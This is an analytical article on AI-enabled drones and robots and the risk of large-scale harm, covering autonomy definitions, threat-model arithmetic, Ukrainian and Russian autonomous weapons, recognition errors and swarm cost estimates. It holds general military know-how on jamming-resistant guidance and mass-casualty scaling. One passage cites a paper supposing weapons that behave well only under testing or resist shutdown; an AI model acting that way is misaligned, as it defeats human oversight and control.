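# AI-Enabled Drones, Robots and the Risk of Large-Scale Harm

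## Drones, autonomy and the parts of a threat model

A drone is a vehicle with no crew on board. It may be controlled by a person over radio, by software, or by both. Most drones in the debate over AI and large-scale harm are aircraft. But in an article for the Modern War Institute, Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone swarms and weapons of mass destruction, uses the word for any uncrewed platform on land, at sea, in the air or in space. Robot is a looser term for a machine that senses its surroundings and moves itself or handles objects. Engineers use the term embodied AI for an AI system that senses and acts through a robot, vehicle or drone.

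Drones and robots matter to AI safety because software cannot by itself move, build or break anything. If a language model writes a plan for an attack, a person or machine still has to carry it out. Machines controlled by software could do that, and armies already use them in very large numbers. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It is much less clear whether the same machines would let a small group, or an AI system acting on its own, kill hundreds of people.

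Military and civilian machines overlap. The long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities are plainly military and a wedding photographer's camera drone is plainly civilian, but first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that pilots steer by watching the camera feed, fall in between. Hobbyists raced them before soldiers armed them. Ground robots carry supplies and bring back the wounded for Ukrainian units, move shelves in warehouses and vacuum floors in homes. Whether a machine counts as military or civilian depends on its owner and purpose, both of which can change after the sale.

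### Who chooses the target

When a drone is remotely controlled, people do nearly everything. CSIS says a typical FPV strike in Ukraine takes three to six people: a pilot, an operator who watches sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who readies the drone and a commander who decides whether to attack. This takes a lot of labour and depends on a continuous radio link. Jamming, hills or distance can cut that link, and the drone then usually crashes or drifts off.

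With terminal guidance, software steers the drone for the last stretch of its flight. Suppose a pilot flies a drone towards a parked truck and marks the truck on the screen, and then a ridge blocks the signal. The software tracks the truck and steers the drone the rest of the way. It replaces some of the pilot's skill and removes the need for a radio link in the final seconds, but a person still chose the truck.

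With autonomous target selection, no person chooses the particular target. The most widely used definition comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Phalanx, a gun that American warships carry against incoming missiles, is an old example. Once its crew switches it on, it can find, track and fire at a missile faster than a person could approve the shot. It still counts as autonomous if a crew member can override it, because the Pentagon's definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises.

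The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, points out that the test therefore concerns the operator's role and has little to do with technical sophistication. A crude weapon that picks its own targets meets the definition, but a very advanced aircraft does not if its pilot approves every shot.

Other writers define autonomy differently, which explains some of the confusion over whether autonomous weapons already exist. Kallenborn reserves "fully autonomous" for weapons that both choose their targets and move themselves, which excludes a fixed gun turret. CSIS sets a still stricter standard for what it calls end-to-end autonomy. The drone must take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellite signals, find the target and decide how to strike. CSIS is inconsistent about whether such drones are in service. It says at one point that no one has fielded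 such autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement is more careful and safer to rely on.

CSIS also wants the definition to cover the command software used to coordinate drones. Ukraine's Delta system combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sensors, and tracks whose drone is where. If such software began assigning targets by itself, a pilot who flew to the assigned point would decide very little, but every drone would still count as remotely controlled. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing categories instead, because officials and commentators routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous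 weapons. In November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, gave themselves two years to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They left open whether it will be legally binding.

A swarm consists of several drones that coordinate with one another. For example, six drones searching a forest for a missing hiker might divide the ground among themselves, then redraw the boundaries when one lands with a flat battery. A large number of drones is not necessarily a swarm. By CSIS's count, Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, but the figure would be the same if each had flown its own route with no contact with the rest. A swarm also doesn't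 have to choose its own targets, since a person could approve each one. Kallenborn points out that approving each target gets harder as the swarm grows, so users of large swarms are pushed towards more autonomy.

### A chain of steps

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, with what means and against what defences. Security engineers use threat models to find the step where an attacker is most likely to fail. AI companies have borrowed the method. For example, in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI sets out to identify the "critical steps" in each major scenario and block its Grok models from helping with them.

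The following example and its numbers are invented. A small group wants to carry out a mass-casualty attack with drones. Each row gives the chance that the group gets past one step, assuming it has got past all the earlier ones.

| Step | What has to happen | Starting case | Knowledge made easier | Materials made easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The group goes through with the attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
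| Knowledge | It learns how | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Materials | It obtains the machines and supplies | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Delivery | The machines can reach the place | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect | They would do the planned harm if nothing stopped them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure of defence | Nobody stops them in time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **All six** | | **0.002** | **0.01** | **0.0025** |

The attack succeeds only if all six steps succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In the starting case, that is 1 in 500. If an AI system raises the chance at the knowledge step from 0.1 to 0.5, the overall chance rises fivefold, to 1 in 100. If the group were instead certain to obtain the materials, the overall chance would rise only to 1 in 400, because that step was already easy.

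Raising the chance of success at one step from *p* to *q* multiplies the whole product by *q*/*p*. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, the largest possible increase is a factor of 1/*p*, which is 10 for a step at 0.1 and 1.25 for a step at 0.8. A claim that AI makes some attack easier therefore means little without a named step and an estimate of how hard that step was before.

A chance can also be multiplied many times and remain small. In its 2025 framework, for example, xAI judges that whatever its models might reveal about nuclear weapons is of no practical use, because states guard nuclear material so strictly. If the value in the materials row is 0.0001, the starting chance drops to 1 in 4 million, and the same fivefold gain in knowledge raises it only to 1 in 800,000. Drones are easier to get, at least in small quantities, since Kallenborn notes that ordinary shops sell basic models.

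The number of attempts matters as much as the chance that each one succeeds. A hundred such groups would carry out an average of 0.2 successful attacks in the starting case and one in the eased case. A tool that helps each group only slightly but leads many more groups to try could do as much damage as a tool that makes a single group highly capable.

The arithmetic changes only one row, but the steps are not independent. Someone who gains the knowledge to plan an attack has probably gained some of the knowledge to deliver it. If the same help that lifts the knowledge step to 0.5 also lifts delivery and effect from 0.5 to 0.75 each, the product rises more than elevenfold instead of fivefold. A single chain also leaves out attackers who fail at one step and try another route. Defenders adapt too, which lowers the risk. Kallenborn suggests that if armed swarms became common, states might hang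 nets everywhere. If better defences cut the chance in the last row from 0.2 to 0.04, the fivefold gain would disappear.

Some harms do not fit a chain of this kind. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that a threat model implies a hostile actor, whereas some dangers from AI have none. He maps these dangers from a hazard to an event to its consequences, which would suit an accident such as a software fault causing a warehouse robot to injure someone. He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex and tightly connected system combine to cause a disaster that none could have caused alone. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these failures tends to underestimate the chance of such a disaster, because one failure makes the next more likely.

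### How much harm counts

The effect row in the table depends on the scale of harm being considered. A group with a 50% chance of killing one person may have almost no chance of killing a thousand, and writers on AI risk use thresholds that differ by many orders of magnitude.

The figures in company policies are at the lower end. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) focused on requests that carried a real risk of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) kept that threshold in August. In December xAI adopted the definition in California's law on frontier AI: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The version in force since 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), contains no figure for deaths or damage and relies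 on the company's judgement of what risk is "acceptable". The hundred-deaths threshold often attributed to xAI is therefore out of date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still uses a figure of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

Vagueness like that in xAI's newer framework is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies against established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

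These thresholds also come with conditions about the kind of attack, which matter for drones. California's definition covers cases where a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. If an extremist followed a chatbot's advice, flew ordinary armed drones into a crowd and killed 60 people, the death toll would exceed the threshold, but the attack would seem to meet none of the three conditions as worded.

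xAI's hundred-deaths rule had a similar gap, because it applied to weapons of mass destruction and to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That is one reason why Kallenborn's proposal to class armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have consequences beyond terminology. No agreed number of deaths defines such weapons. Kallenborn mentions one thousand and two thousand casualties as possible lines, and cites a review by Seth Carus that found twenty different definitions within the US government alone.

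A global catastrophe is far larger than this. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, and Chin sets the threshold for a catastrophe at roughly several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Existential risks are a narrower and worse category. They threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and human extinction is the clearest example.

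Large-scale harm here means about a hundred deaths or more. Several million deaths would be tens of thousands of times that threshold, and extinction would be a thousand or more times larger again. Evidence that drones could kill a hundred people is not evidence that they could cause extinction, because the number of machines, the time available to defenders and the help an attacker needs all change with scale.

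### Two claims about physical capability

Physical capability means the power to move, build, repair or destroy things, directly or through machines and people. Two claims about it are in tension.

According to the first, physical dependence limits AI threats. However good the software becomes, an attack still has to pass through the materials and delivery steps, where cleverness helps less than money, access and time. An AI system acting against people would also depend on them for electricity, chips, buildings and repairs. It could do without them only if it were part of what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. On this view, at least one row of the table stays close to zero.

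The second claim is that connected machines widen the threat. Drones, cars and robots are already among people and linked to networks, so an intruder who took control of them would not need to buy or deliver anything. Each connected machine also enlarges the attack surface, the set of points at which an outsider could gain influence over a system. If this is right, a single computer intrusion would replace the hardest physical steps, and AI has been improving quickly at computer intrusion. In December 2025 xAI rated its models below a human professional at offensive hacking. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift".

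Both claims could be true at different scales. A few hundred hijacked vehicles might kill a great many people in an afternoon and still leave an AI system wholly dependent on the technicians who keep its data centre running. The two sides disagree about how many machines a single intrusion can reach, how much harm each machine can do before its owner shuts it off, and how long AI systems will need people.

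## What AI changes in a drone

The crew of a first-person-view (FPV) attack drone has to navigate, spot targets, choose one and steer the drone into it. When many drones fly at once, someone also has to keep the crews from interfering with each other. Software can take over any of these jobs without the others. A crew can launch drones one after another if the drones find their own targets, but a drone that only steers itself for ten seconds still needs its crew for the rest of the flight.

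### Five functions

A drone normally works out its position from satellite signals such as GPS. When it cannot receive them, software can instead estimate its position from a camera's view of the ground and terrain images that the crew loaded before launch, then change the drone's course. Ukrainian military intelligence concluded that Russia's V2U drone navigates this way, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

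Software can also measure how the ground shifts from one camera frame to the next and work out how far the drone has moved. Errors add up, so if the estimate is off by 1 percent, the drone will be 2 kilometres out after 200 kilometres unless it recognises a landmark on the way. Fog, snow and darkness hide landmarks, and height makes them harder to pick out. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study of the war up to the end of 2024, reports that the American company Skydio could at first use such navigation only below 30 metres and later extended it to 300. The software steers the drone along the route, but people still plan it. An operator of Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone usually received a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission.

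Object recognition software draws a box around part of a camera image and labels it with the category that fits best, such as "truck" or "tank". Developers train the software on example images, often from combat footage. According to CSIS, the distance at which it could recognise a target in combat grew from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre. The software replaces an observer who would otherwise watch the feed for hours and get tired.

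Recognition software fails when one thing looks like another. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares the camera image with stored examples but does not understand the situation as an operator would. A van full of soldiers and a van full of refugees may match the same example. CSIS says AI software can identify some decoys that fool people, but also lists decoys, camouflage, bad weather and dense cities among the software's main problems. Developers have to keep retraining the software as the other side changes its disguises.

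Terminal guidance uses the camera feed to steer the drone to a target the pilot has marked on the screen. In the module that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes for FPV drones, one algorithm tracks the target, a second flies the drone and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. A similar module from NORDA Dynamics could take control 400 metres from the target in early versions and 2,000 metres away by summer 2025, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). The newspaper's reporter watched a drone with this module chase a car through half an hour of turns, but noted that the conditions were easy, with daylight, open fields and no other vehicle to confuse with the target.

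Terminal guidance takes over the hardest part of an ordinary pilot's work, though it can lose an object that passes behind an obstacle and is usually less accurate than a skilled pilot. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day, and that drones with them hit their targets several times as often as drones without them. Anyone who obtains the software therefore needs less knowledge to carry out an attack, but someone must still bring each drone close to the target.

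Searching an area for targets is a bigger change. An operator sets a boundary and a list of categories, such as fuel trucks, and the software selects one object to attack. Terminal guidance then flies the drone into it. The software replaces the person who decides what to hit, so a drone with this function is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Recognition works as before, but its mistakes have worse consequences because there is no pilot to catch a wrong label before the drone attacks.

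Drones in a swarm share their positions, remaining battery and what they have seen, and software uses this to divide the work. This replaces the crews' conversations over radio and chat. Because the drones must exchange messages, a swarm might be broken up by jamming that would not stop a single self-guided drone. If one drone mislabels what it sees, it might also send the others to the same wrong place. The New York Times described an app that lets Ukrainian pilots hand control of a drone to one another and arrange drones into closely timed attacks. It called this a step towards computer-managed swarms.

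### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

A jammer sends out radio noise on the frequencies drones use, blocking signals from the pilot and satellites. In 2025 a Ukrainian crew set out to attack a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where they believed a Russian drone team was hiding. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. The third was a Bumblebee, from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google. The pilot and his navigator picked out the building, checked it against a map and flipped a switch. The drone lost its radio link on the way down and hit the building anyway, The New York Times reported. It is unclear whether anyone inside was hurt.

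Drones that need no signal become more useful as the enemy's jamming improves. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said on 2 December 2026 that Kyiv has separate systems to jam satellite navigation and radio control, and that Russia now attacks the city with drones that guide themselves. Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* reported his comments in Romanian. Ukrainian crews face the same pressure to use self-guided drones, because Russia jams their signals and, CSIS found, Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt them too.

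Crews can work around jamming without letting software choose targets. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. With terminal guidance, a person can pick the target before the link fails. Area search becomes attractive when the crew cannot see the target, such as a lorry far behind the front that will have moved by the time the drone arrives.

A shortage of people adds to the pressure to automate. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* puts Russia's advantage in manpower at about three to one, and Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that drone pilots have become prime targets. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law and sells the technology, argues that a country that refuses to let AI make decisions will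 lose to one that allows it, because machines decide in microseconds and people take minutes or longer. His argument is stronger for an interceptor chasing a jet-powered drone, where fractions of a second matter, than for an attack on a fuel depot, where they hardly do.

### Systems in service

Most public information about these drones comes from their makers or from governments at war, and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

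The Fourth Law's guidance module is the clearest example on the Ukrainian side. It cost about $50 to $100 in CSIS's study, and Mint's *How Ukraine uses cheap AI-guided drones to deadly effect against Russia* reported in December 2024 that dozens of front-line units already had the technology. The company now also sells a complete drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, in which software controls the last 500 metres. NPR watched a test outside Kyiv in which the pilot marked a moving car and let go of the controls, and the drone flew to the car on its own. The test is good evidence that terminal guidance works in a field trial, but most of the evidence about combat comes from the company itself. Azhnyuk said that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective" but gave no measurement. The company says that people select every target, and the test was consistent with that.

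Such modules are still rare compared with the total number of drones. NORDA Dynamics had supplied more than 50,000 by the end of 2025. Azhnyuk said in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026) that Ukraine would produce over 7 million FPV drones in 2026. NORDA's total is less than 1 percent of that, although other companies make modules too.

The maker of the Bumblebee claimed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and pilots told The New York Times of thousands more. Two intelligence reports by Russian analysts, who had no reason to promote a Ukrainian product, support the claim that it is a serious weapon. In one report, based on a damaged Bumblebee, the analysts noted the faults of a prototype but praised the electronics and predicted wider use.

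Ukraine's Hornet drone appears to search for its own targets. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets (Teslova, May 2026). In July, Trench Art's *Autonomous attack drones are pummeling Russian supply lines* (2026) described strikes on vehicles behind the front. Brown is independent of the Ukrainian army, but it is unclear from his description whether an operator approves each strike. The Hornet is an autonomous weapon if it strikes without that approval, and otherwise a long-range drone with good recognition software.

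Russia has used the V2U drone in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ukraine's military intelligence took one apart, found a small commercial Nvidia computer inside, and assessed that the drone could select targets as well as navigate.

The case with the most public evidence involves the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. On 3 July 2026, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on AI-controlled Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. Three days later, one of them hit a wall near a petrol station in the city and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators told Kramer that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and that software chose the exact target on arrival, most likely propane tanks. Meduza's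 *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and about six flew together without transmitting anything. Investigators also found Nvidia computers that held terrain images and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

Independent sources have confirmed only part of this account. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia identified the model from the pictures. The missing antennas rule out ordinary radio control, but the drone could have used a camera, a computer and terrain images only to navigate. The strongest evidence that the software chose targets is its code, and the public description of that code comes from Ukrainian officials. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said the strike would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians.

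Evidence about the larger Geran drones, Russia's versions of the Shahed, comes mostly from assessments by Ukrainian officials. In October 2026 Colonel Yurii Cherevashchenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, said that jet-powered Geran-4s carry machine vision that can recognise and follow targets. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports that he also believed Russia was using AI to plan its raids, but found the extent of its AI use hard to judge. In December the analyst Oleg Katkov said in Channel 24's *Ориентируются без GPS и атакуют гражданские объекты* that the Geran-5 searches an area and attacks with no operator, and that Russia trains the software to recognise city buses and private cars. He attributed the claim about buses and cars to unspecified data.

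Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces had tried a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that its targets were fuel stores and military equipment. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told New Scientist that in an earlier test, in 2024, ten quadcopters in "Terminator Mode" had killed a couple of soldiers and hit a truck. The crews worked out the result afterwards by sending piloted drones to look. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) treats his account as the best evidence so far that an AI has killed people at its own discretion, while Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed.

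### Recognition errors and the people who remain

Rob Lee, an analyst at the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, wrote in December 2026 that Russia was using AI-equipped drones, Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), citing the BBC, reports him as saying that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors. OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on the same remarks, specifies many false positives, in which the software labels something a target when it is not. Lee said that no one should use automatic recognition without human involvement, because of the danger to civilians. But he also said that some of the Russian drones operate fully autonomously, while others mix remote and automatic control.

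Neither report gives an error rate, but even a low rate can produce mostly wrong targets where civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones. In a hypothetical example, recognition software correctly labels 90 percent of military trucks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for them. In a city district with 1,000 civilian vehicles and 5 military trucks, it would flag about 10 civilian vehicles and 4 or 5 trucks, so roughly two in three flagged vehicles would be civilian. On a supply road with 50 military trucks and 10 civilian cars, it would flag about 45 trucks and, nine times out of ten, no cars.

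Suppose the software detects a share *d* of military vehicles and wrongly flags a share *f* of civilian ones. If there are *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles, the expected civilian share of flagged vehicles is about *fC* / (*fC* + *dM*). The same software can therefore be fairly safe on a military road and indiscriminate in a city. Long searches increase the risk because the drone passes more objects that it could mislabel. Beskrestnov said that when jamming prevents identification, some Russian drones keep searching until they run out of fuel, and other versions may strike without precisely identifying a target.

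Ukrainian practitioners mostly expect drones to keep having human operators. One expert quoted by UNN does not think operators will disappear in the short or medium term, and gives the example of a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres alone, develops a fault and becomes a danger to friendly troops or civilians. Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian arms company Fire Point, says its drones compare the ground with a map for a final correction, but that a person should make the final decision. An officer who integrates new technology into a Ukrainian brigade told The New York Times that progress towards a flexible autonomous weapon was like climbing the Empire State Building, and that they were still on the first floor.

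Terekh's statement is about who ought to decide, and an army under enough pressure might ignore it. The Kyiv Independent argued on technical grounds in 2025 that a small drone cannot carry a computer powerful enough to make life-or-death decisions. That argument is persuasive for a drone that must tell a soldier from a farmer in a crowded village, but weaker for one that only has to find a propane tank, since a computer costing a few hundred dollars seems to have been enough for that in Zaporizhzhia.

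### Whether autonomous weapons can be predictable

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that even rigorous testing cannot make such weapons reliable. A weapon can select targets only by sorting people and objects into categories, so it has all the weaknesses of classification software. Developers usually train this software on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest, but as a war goes on, the battlefield stops resembling the dataset. If soldiers get new uniforms, for example, the software may become less accurate. Engineers also have little insight into how a neural network reaches its results, so it is hard to predict what kinds of scenes it will misclassify.

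Their next group of problems concerns goals. A system may learn a goal that matches its designers' intention in training but not elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Colijn and Podar imagine a surveillance drone that is supposed to track enemy movements but starts following aid convoys, and a weapon that is supposed to reduce the sound of gunfire but attacks building sites and fireworks. They also warn that a system might behave well only while people test it, or might resist being switched off.

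The first part of this case applies to drones now in use, because drift and opaque classification affect any image recogniser. The second part fits them poorly because, as their makers and investigators describe it, the software in a Lupynis or a Molniya is a trained recogniser connected to flight controls, with no plan that a shutdown would disrupt. The paper illustrates its risks with hypothetical scenarios and presents no tests of actual weapons. Operators can still lose control of a drone even if nothing in its software resists shutdown, since a drone with no antenna cannot receive a recall order.

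Azhnyuk compares his drones to calculators and says they are no more likely to rise up than a warehouse of artillery shells. A stronger reply to Colijn and Podar is that people can restrict a weapon to one kind of object, in one place, for a short time. The Phalanx gun works this way, since few things fly at a warship the way a missile does. The supply road calculation also supports this reply, because keeping a weapon inside an area with few civilians removes most of the chances for error. Kramer reports that some experts even argue that AI should be required in weapons, since nothing checks what is beneath an ordinary bomb or shell as it falls.

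Geographic limits depend on the drone's navigation software, so a navigation error can carry the weapon out of the area where its target recognition was safe. Time limits help only if the drone follows them even when it has found no target.

The attack in Zaporizhzhia also shows that narrow limits on a drone protect civilians only when the user wants to protect them. By the Ukrainian account, the drone was sent to hit propane tanks at one petrol station, a narrow task in a small area. It failed to clear a block of flats on its approach, Tom's Hardware reports, and exploded near people sheltering below. Better navigation might have saved them, but the drone would then have hit the petrol station. An army that follows the laws of war may refuse a weapon with many false positives, but an attacker who wants to kill civilians has much less reason to care about such errors.

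### Autonomy and swarms at the end of 2026

Judgements about autonomy have become outdated within months. CSIS studied the war up to the end of 2024 and found no real autonomy on the battlefield. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reported that neither side had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. In December 2025, The New York Times still knew of no drone that automated every step of a combat mission. A year later, Lee and Beskrestnov both described self-guided attacks on Kyiv.

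By the end of 2026, both sides routinely used terminal guidance, although pilots guided far more drones all the way to the target. Weapons that select their own targets, by the Pentagon's definition, were very probably used in combat too. The evidence is strongest for the Molniya and weaker for the Geran and the Hornet. The number of such drones that operate without human approval is unknown. CSIS's standard of end-to-end autonomy is harder to meet, because even in Zaporizhzhia people chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there.

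There is much less evidence for true swarms. CSIS knew only of small experiments in 2024. The half-dozen drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack transmitted no radio signals, so they were probably launched as a group and unable to divide targets among themselves. Cherevashchenko suspects that Russia needed automated systems to coordinate its waves of drones against Odesa in 2026, but a computer on the ground can schedule launches without the drones communicating with each other.

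An attacker can use hundreds of drones at once without the drones coordinating as a swarm. When drones find their own targets, the crew does not have to guide each one, so the size of an attack depends more on how many drones the attacker can buy and launch, and how many get past the defences.

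## From drones launched to people killed

Three quantities determine how many people a drone attack kills: the number of drones the attacker launches (*N*), the share that arrive (*a*) and the average number of people each arriving drone kills (*k*). Multiplying them gives the death toll:

deaths = *N* × *a* × *k*

If an attacker launches 1,000 drones (*N*), a fifth of them arrive (*a*) and each arrival kills an average of 0.5 people (*k*), 100 people die. Writers who call drones weapons of mass destruction argue mainly that *N* can grow almost without limit. Sceptics reply that factories and budgets limit *N*, defences keep *a* low and shelter keeps *k* low. Russia launched more than 54,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025, so there is now enough data for a rough test.

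### The argument from scale

In 2017 the AI researcher Stuart Russell showed the short film *Slaughterbots* at a UN meeting on conventional weapons. In the film, swarms of drones kill activists and politicians, and their fictional manufacturer claims that $25 million worth could kill half the people in a city. For a city of 200,000 people, that would be $250 per death.

Kallenborn opens his Modern War Institute article with this film and argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms belong in the same legal class as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He sees few limits on how large a swarm can become. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 two years later, and he writes that the larger swarm could certainly have caused mass casualties if every drone had carried a bomb.

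He also argues that such swarms cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and that they are too large for people to supervise each drone. Software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, or detect that a soldier is too badly wounded to fight. He thinks this may require nearly human intelligence. He expects fewer mistakes at sea, because warships look different from merchant ships and there are no trees to hide them.

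If governments accepted Kallenborn's classification, the treaties that restrict weapons of mass destruction on the seabed and in outer space would apply to these swarms, and export controls could follow. He admits that inspectors would struggle to verify any ban, because what makes a swarm fully autonomous is mostly its code.

Kallenborn reports that some critics reject the term "weapon of mass destruction" because it is vague, politicians can abuse it, and it implies that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are equally dangerous. His own proposal has a related weakness, because it classifies a weapon by how it works and ignores how many people it can kill. Two small armed drones that coordinate and choose their own targets would count as a weapon of mass destruction. He seems aware of the problem, since he says that two drones attacking a military base during a war should probably not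 prompt outside intervention, while ten thousand attacking civilians might.

Russia's largest raids would probably not qualify under this definition, because there is little evidence that the drones coordinate with one another. United Nations in Ukraine (2025) reported that Russia sent 810 attack drones and 13 missiles in one night in September 2025, a record at the time. The definition is a poor guide to mass destruction if it covers two drones but probably excludes a raid of that size. The ability to add more units also does not distinguish drones from older weapons. Large numbers of conventional bombs destroyed much of Dresden, a case Kallenborn himself mentions.

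When Kallenborn wrote, almost nobody had attacked with drones in large numbers. His closest example was a raid in January 2018, when Syrian rebels sent ten crude drones against a Russian base. Russia said it had defeated the drones, while a rebel group claimed to have destroyed a $400 million missile launcher. Kallenborn trusted neither account.

### Attackers who accept any target

Felix Choussat (2026), who studies the geopolitics of AI at the Center for AI Safety, argues that drones could become capable of mass killing before they are much use to a careful army. A drone that attacks civilians indiscriminately only has to detect a person and reach them, whereas a soldier's drone has to recognise its own side, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle.

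Choussat says that drones have been able to map the inside of buildings and find people since at least 2022. They cost tens of thousands of dollars, partly because they are meant to be reused. He expects a disposable version to cost only thousands within a few years, if it doesn't already. He thinks the great powers would gain little from such weapons, but weaker states might want them as a deterrent. He considers them easier to contain than a disease and better able than chemical weapons to threaten a whole city.

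Choussat's claim about target selection is sound. It follows from what the two tasks require, and the software in Russia's Molniya drones already appears to choose among objects without a pilot. It is less certain that these abilities can be combined into a working weapon. Choussat calls the remaining work "integration" and thinks it is more about mission design than engineering, but he describes no test in which one cheap drone performs the whole task. He also doesn't estimate how many people each drone would kill. He forecasts that swarms of thousands or even millions of drones will become universally available in 5, 10 or 15 years, which will be hard to check soon.

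How small a lethal drone can be is also disputed. Choussat says a 30-gram drone can fly for about half an hour and an armed FPV drone for about 15 minutes. He argues that killing an unprotected person takes far less than wrecking a vehicle, so weapons could be small, cheap and numerous. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, doubt that the smallest drones will do much more than reconnaissance, because such drones have too little power, range, computing capacity and lift. If they are right, lethal drones have to be bigger and more expensive, and an attacker can afford fewer of them.

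### Cost and production

Maas and colleagues ask whether swarms could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions within minutes to several years. They start from an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, who argued that small anti-personnel drones might cost $100 each. If half of them succeed and each success kills one person, killing 100,000 people takes 200,000 drones, or $20 million. Aguirre doubled that to cover delivery, bringing the total to $40 million, or $400 per death, which is close to the price in Russell's film.

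Nuclear weapons cost about as much as such a swarm. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead and $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads. The Hiroshima bomb, small by later standards, killed at least 140,000 people. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. Swarms might still attract a government that cannot obtain nuclear material.

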